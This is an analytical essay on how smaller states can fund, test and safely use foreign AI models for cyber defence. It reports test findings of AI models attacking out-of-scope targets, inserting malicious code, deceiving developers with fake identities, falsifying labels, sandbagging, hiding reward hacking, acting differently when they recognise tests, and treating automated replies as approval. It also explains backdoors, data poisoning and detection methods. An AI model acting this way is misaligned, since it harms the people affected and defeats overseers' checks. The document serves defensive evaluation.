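*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his estimate of about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. At $125 billion a year, that is less than half of the $286 billion private investors put into American AI in 2025. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford it, though Leicht expects trouble persuading their treasuries.

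In his essay, Leicht suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend too much on the United States for security. Washington could offer any member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, so members would have to commit most of their money, staff and computing sites at the start. He accepts that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea is hopeless.

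There is a good case for that reading. The coalition can't buy the leading laboratories' experience, and Leicht himself notes that xAI and Meta are struggling despite being close to the frontier. The coalition would probably also have to buy American chips, so the United States could obstruct the project from the start.

Supporters can point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that European governments built partly because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. But a navigation satellite remains useful for years, while a frontier model can fall behind in months, so the coalition would have to keep paying after the first four years.

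### When each option fails

Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the frontier premium (the lead the best systems have over cheaper ones). These two factors give four possible futures, which the table applies to the four options.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Open-weight models do nearly everything, and a joint frontier model wastes money | Open-weight models miss important flaws, but there is time to negotiate access or build something |
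| Fast progress | Stored weights age quickly, so the state must keep installing new ones | The producer may cut off access, open-weight models fall further behind, and a joint model may come too late |

They call the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, the leading companies stop others from training cheaper models on their models' answers, so the gap widens. The United States then restricts access to its best systems, though allied governments might still get some. They think the best option for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

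An access agreement is most likely to fail when the state relying on it needs it most. A shared service would fail in the same scenarios as domestic computers, because both run the same models.

The premium a state faces can also vary by task. At present, it seems small for sorting alerts and large for finding new flaws, which is a reason to buy different AI for each.

### What to do with $100 million

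A small state with no chip industry and $100 million to spend over four years could fund one five-thousandth of Leicht's joint model. If it spent everything on chips, it would get 2,000 to 3,300 of them and have nothing left for staff or electricity. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power and still couldn't prevent the loss of access in June.

The state can realistically get access to frontier models, run open-weight models domestically, or do both. The table uses the same assumptions as before to show how many flaws an attacker with the latest model could find that the state has missed.

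| Choice | Normal times | After a 19-day cutoff | After a year's cutoff | Sorting of alerts during a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier access only | 0 | 3 | 60 | Stops |
| Open-weight models only | 30 | 30 | 30 | Continues |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 30 | Continues |

If alert sorting stopped for nineteen days, analysts would have to spend about 3,000 extra hours checking alerts. That didn't happen in June because older models stayed available, but a broader order could cause it. If open-weight releases also stopped, a state with both kinds of model would miss 60 flaws over a year, though it could still sort its alerts.

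Buying both is clearly best if the state can afford it, and the AI turns out to be a fairly small part of the bill. One possible budget looks like this:

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Updates, security keys, separated networks, offline backups and longer logs | 35 |
| Fifty analysts and engineers | 20 |
| Four groups of 64 chips at two sites, with power and maintenance | 18 |
| Frontier access, mainly for searching the state's own software | 10 |
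| A share in a regional team that tests models | 10 |
| Reserve for emergencies and replacements | 7 |

Basic security gets the largest share because Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. The staff cost is based on $100,000 per person a year. The chips themselves would cost $8 million to $13 million. With two sites, a fire or power cut at one won't stop the sorting of alerts.

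Finding a flaw cost roughly $5,000 in DARPA's contest. At that rate, a quarter of the money for frontier access would pay for finding 500 flaws. To get into a restricted programme, the state would also have to apply, meet the provider's security requirements and probably ask its diplomats to help. If it isn't admitted, it could pay for a search by a security company that has access, but it would have to show that company its code.

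The state can't afford its own version of AISI, but ten states that each paid $2.5 million a year could run one together.

The state should also practise losing access. Twice a year, without warning, it could block its frontier accounts for a day and see whether the home models can do the work instead. If the analysts can't clear the day's alerts, the state should fix that before it spends more on frontier access.

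## Testing whether an imported model can be trusted

A state that uses foreign models to sort its alerts and search its software for flaws gives those models a good deal of power over its defence. A faulty model could discard an important alert or leave a serious flaw out of its report. The state probably bought the model because its staff could not do all of this work themselves, so they might not notice the error.

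Testers have to rely on indirect evidence because nobody can read the model's 2.8 trillion numbers to see what it does, as an expert can read ordinary software line by line.

### Accidents, planted behaviour and later changes

Some misbehaviour is an accident of training. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and a model may learn to bypass any obstacle to finishing them. In a simulation described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

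Someone can also deliberately plant misbehaviour in a model as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain date. A developer can train a backdoor into a model directly. An outsider can try to plant one by publishing poisoned documents that a developer might collect as training data. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to give each size a backdoor. The backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and nobody knows whether so few documents could plant something more complicated in a frontier model. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that attackers are already poisoning public code collections, which may end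 up in the training data of new models.

The provider can also change a model after the customer has tested it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a "soft kill switch", in which a provider under pressure from its government slows a foreign customer's service, makes the answers less accurate or substitutes an older model. The provider could plausibly deny it, because the same problems also happen by accident. For example, three software faults made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks in August and September 2025.

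Even after testers find harmful behaviour in a model, it can be hard to tell whether it was planted or accidental. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, rising to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Whatever the cause, a ministry in a country that has quarrelled with Beijing would want to know whether including its own name in a request had a similar effect.

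The tests differ mainly in what access they need.

| Test | Access needed | What it finds best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | The running model, preferably without safeguards | Fairly common misbehaviour | Rare triggers, and models that recognise tests |
| Examining the model's internal workings | The weights | Signs of some backdoors and hidden abilities | The methods are new and unreliable |
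| Inspecting training records | The developer's data | The source of a planted behaviour | The records are huge, and may be incomplete |
| Monitoring in use | The state's own logs | Later changes, and rare faults | The model already has access to real systems |

A state that runs an open-weight model has the weights but seldom the training data. A provider's customer normally has neither.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

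AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, using simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other language models wrote the replies from the simulated internet, so Astra's actions could not reach any real system. AISI based the scenario on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

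Astra often attacked targets outside the exercise. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people would install, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

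The system card separately reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal but don't remove the problem.

OpenAI, by contrast, had concluded from its own tests as a whole that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company put decoy systems next to very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. These results and the earlier ones can both be true, because a model can improve in one situation and get worse in another. But a government that had seen only OpenAI's tests would have missed a dangerous behaviour, which is a strong reason to have outside testers.

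AISI needed unusual access to find this out. OpenAI supplied Astra before release, with the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks switched off. AISI could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Without the chain of thought, the testers would not have known that Astra sometimes recognised a reply as automated and went ahead anyway. AISI also has its own testing software and more than 100 technical staff, though only some of them would have worked on Astra.

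Such testing has its own dangers. In one AISI test, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A small institute without a team watching its own network might have taken much longer.

### What a clean result leaves open

If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of runs, as Astra did under the stricter instructions, a tester who made 100 runs would have a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 750 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

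If 500 test runs produce no bad outcomes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad outcomes is below about 0.6%. A government that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day could still have up to about 60 bad outcomes a day.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, but a backdoor activates only on a trigger, which the tests may not include. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Testers can try likely triggers first, such as the names of ministries, and CrowdStrike's result shows that this sometimes works. But if they find nothing, a backdoor with a less obvious trigger could still be there.

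A clean result also covers only the behaviour that testers thought to check. AISI based its Astra test on things earlier models had done, and it calls spotting new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. It has also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. AISI checks the transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has affected its published results, but it can't rule out undetected cheating.

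### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because details such as an implausible email address or an overly tidy file reveal that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought for two of them. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples.

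One of Apollo's tests asked models to label data for a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard low rates like this as substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because Astra often recognised tests and the testing time was short.

The effect depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it misbehaves in a share m of real tasks, recognises a share a of tests, and behaves well whenever it does, then testers will see misbehaviour in

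m × (1 − a)

of their runs. With m at 1% and a at 50%, they see 0.5%, which understates the problem by half. If a is 99%, they see 0.01%, and 500 runs will probably all be clean.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's tests, Astra's output often described the environment as possibly simulated. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. AISI thinks Astra might also attack real systems, partly because other models have wrongly described a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

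Better disguises are difficult to make. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into an isolated part of its research platform after removing some of the obvious clues. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given to AI models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol complete it. Sol also compared Astra's version with the original, and picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. A state could build similar tests from last year's alerts and repairs, and run them on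 its own computers for any model it was considering.

### Looking inside the model

A model computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights can record these numbers and look for patterns. A common method is the probe, a small formula fitted to examples of good and bad behaviour and then used to classify new cases.

AISI published a trial of ten detection methods in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests to hide what they could do. Another team had to work out which ones. A state might face a model that is generally good at finding flaws but overlooks those its maker wants to exploit.

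The second team could not reliably pick out the altered models. Asking questions failed because the altered models convincingly imitated a weaker model's answers. Probes did better, but other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make the results misleading. Training each suspect model a little further on the task worked best, since even one correct example brought out its full ability. However, this sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. A state that mainly wants a working model could do the extra training anyway.

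In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests whether any of them changes its behaviour in a suspicious way. Microsoft tried this on models with up to 14 billion weights, which are far smaller than Kimi K3. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it might well miss a backdoor that makes a model write slightly worse code.

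Researchers can also use a model's weights to make it less likely to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved better partly because it recognised them. An outside tester could try this on an open-weight model but not on a closed one.

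### Training records

Training records can show where a behaviour came from. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high marks by exploiting an automated grader's odd preferences, and not to admit this. Four teams then had three days to discover what was wrong. One team could only question the model, and it failed. The other three had the weights and the training data, and they succeeded, partly by searching the training documents for suspicious themes.

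Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference. Unlike a government buying a model, the teams also knew there was something to find and had received all the relevant data from the developer.

The quantity of data is another problem. If 250 of a model's billion training documents are poisoned, an inspector who reads a million at random has only a 22% chance of coming across one, and might not recognise it. Software can search all the documents, but only for signs that somebody has specified.

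Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. The Swiss model Apertus is an exception, and outsiders can inspect both its data and its training methods. For a job that Apertus does well enough, such as translating confidential documents, this openness may matter more than the higher scores of a model whose training data and methods are secret. A state can't demand such records from a foreign company without an inspection agreement.

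### Monitoring in use

Some faults appear only in long, real tasks. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment before introducing the model inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while employees used the model under supervision. The paper concludes that tests before release are necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control.

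Such behaviour can be rare. In OpenAI's exercise with past tasks, its monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 73 of the 54,218 tasks and by Astra in 34, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a ministry that gave Astra a hundred such tasks a day could expect a serious case about every sixteen days. To catch them, it would need to record everything the model read and did, and have somebody look at the unusual cases.

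Providers keep their own records, but customers have to trust the providers' interpretation of them. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched its test records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but Anthropic's own model did the review, and no outsider repeated the review.

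A customer can detect some later changes to a model without the provider's help. Suppose a ministry gives a model 200 problems with known answers every day, and it normally solves about 180. Chance alone would usually keep the score between 172 and 188, so a fall to 160 is a clear warning. A single score of 176 means little, but if the average over ten days is 176, something has probably changed. The ministry should mix the problems into ordinary work and replace them often, or the provider could learn to recognise them.

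Open-weight models are easier to check. A fingerprint of the file shows whether anyone has altered the state's stored copy since it arrived, though not whether the original was sound. A state that rents such a model from a cloud company can compare the rented model's answers with those from the published weights. Stanford researchers did this in 2024 for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave measurably different answers. Some of those services may simply have compressed the model to save money.

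### Must the tester be able to build such models?

AISI has never trained a frontier model, but it found something in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. This kind of testing mainly requires access to the model, computing power, good test software and people who can think of realistic situations. AISI gives away some of its software, so other institutes don't have to write all of their own.

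Knowledge of ordinary computer security also helps. In 2025 a team from CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI and took over the computer in about half of its attempts. This required specialists in both computer security and AI, but not the ability to train a rival to ChatGPT.

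However, AISI's leaders include people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Examining a model's internal workings takes people who have trained at least small models, because the best way to learn is to plant a fault in one and see whether colleagues can find it. A small state could do this with open-weight models. It could also require its testers to find planted faults regularly, much as the OPCW requires its laboratories to identify test samples.

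Testing might come to require frontier AI if models get so good at hiding their behaviour that only a similarly capable model could detect it. But a borrowed model might have the same fault as the one it was testing, especially if both came from the same developer.

### Institutes in other countries

For most governments, the main obstacle to testing a model is getting access to it. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. OpenAI describes its arrangements with the two institutes as voluntary, so it could presumably end them.

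Money matters too, as the table shows. The dollar figures for Britain and Canada are approximate.

| Institute | Budget | Organisation | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | £66 million a year ($88 million) | Over 100 technical staff in government | Many tests of named models, including Astra and Kimi K3 |
| CAISI (United States) | About $10 million in 2026 | A government centre | Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the ChatGPT Agent flaws |
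| Canada | C$50 million over five years ($7 million a year) | A government office that also funds outside researchers | Guidance for testers, and joint tests |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years for the wider field of digital trust | A university centre working with a government agency | Joint tests |

The British government had planned to spend £60 million a year on AISI from 2026 to 2030, according to its science ministry, DSIT. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

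The Canadian budget comes from Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute*, which cites the launch announcement. The institute's work includes a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The programme's projects go beyond testing models and include networks on faked evidence in court and on linguistic inequality. The institute's government side runs joint tests with other countries and in July 2026 published advice on what testers should share. In April Canada's AI minister said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. That sounds more like access to documents than to an unreleased model, and a company's procedures are weak evidence of how its models behave.

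Singapore gave the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The S$50 million reported by The Edge Singapore was for digital trust research in general, so the institute's own budget may be much smaller. Singapore has been prominent in joint testing. In an exercise on AI agents published in July 2025, it led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led on cybersecurity.

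Neither Canada nor Singapore appears to have published anything like AISI's findings on Astra, probably because they have a tenth of AISI's money or less and no early access to the models. States in this position could share the work. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange findings, methods and possibly staff with AISI, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The ten-state team suggested earlier would have $25 million a year, more than CAISI has. It could test the open-weight models its members run, in their languages and on their kinds of work, without asking any company for permission.

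### When the tests are inconclusive

A government will usually have to decide whether to use a model without knowing if it is safe, but it can limit what the model can do. For example, a model that sorts alerts needs to read and label them, but doesn't need internet access or the power to delete anything. With those restrictions, the worst it can do directly is attach the wrong label, whether the cause is an accident, a backdoor or a change by the provider.

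To reduce that danger, the government can use two unrelated models and discard an alert only if both judge it false. In the earlier example, one model removed 95% of the 1,000 daily false alarms but also lost 5% of the real alerts. If two such models make their mistakes independently, together they lose only 0.25% of real alerts. If one model has a backdoor that hides a particular attacker, the other still keeps 95% of that attacker's alerts. However, about 98 false alarms remain each day instead of 50, which adds about eight hours of work.

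This only works if the models are unrelated. Two products with different names may both be adapted from the same model, such as Llama or Qwen, and share a hidden fault. Models from different developers may also have been trained on much of the same text.

Human approval suits actions that are risky but not urgent. Instructing the model to ask for approval isn't enough, because it may not follow the instruction. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of cases, and still did so in 7.4% when its instructions listed the actions that needed the user's approval. The same change lowered Astra's rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%. In AISI's tests, Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. The software around the model should therefore block the action until a named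 person approves it. That person needs time to consider each request, since someone who has to approve 500 a day will soon stop reading them.

The remaining choice is to do without the model. This makes sense where one wrong action could be disastrous, as in controlling a dam, or where ordinary software already works well enough. Elsewhere it can be expensive. Without a model to sort the alerts, the government in the example would need about thirty analysts instead of two. It might accept that cost for the network that carries its diplomatic messages, but probably not for every town council's network.
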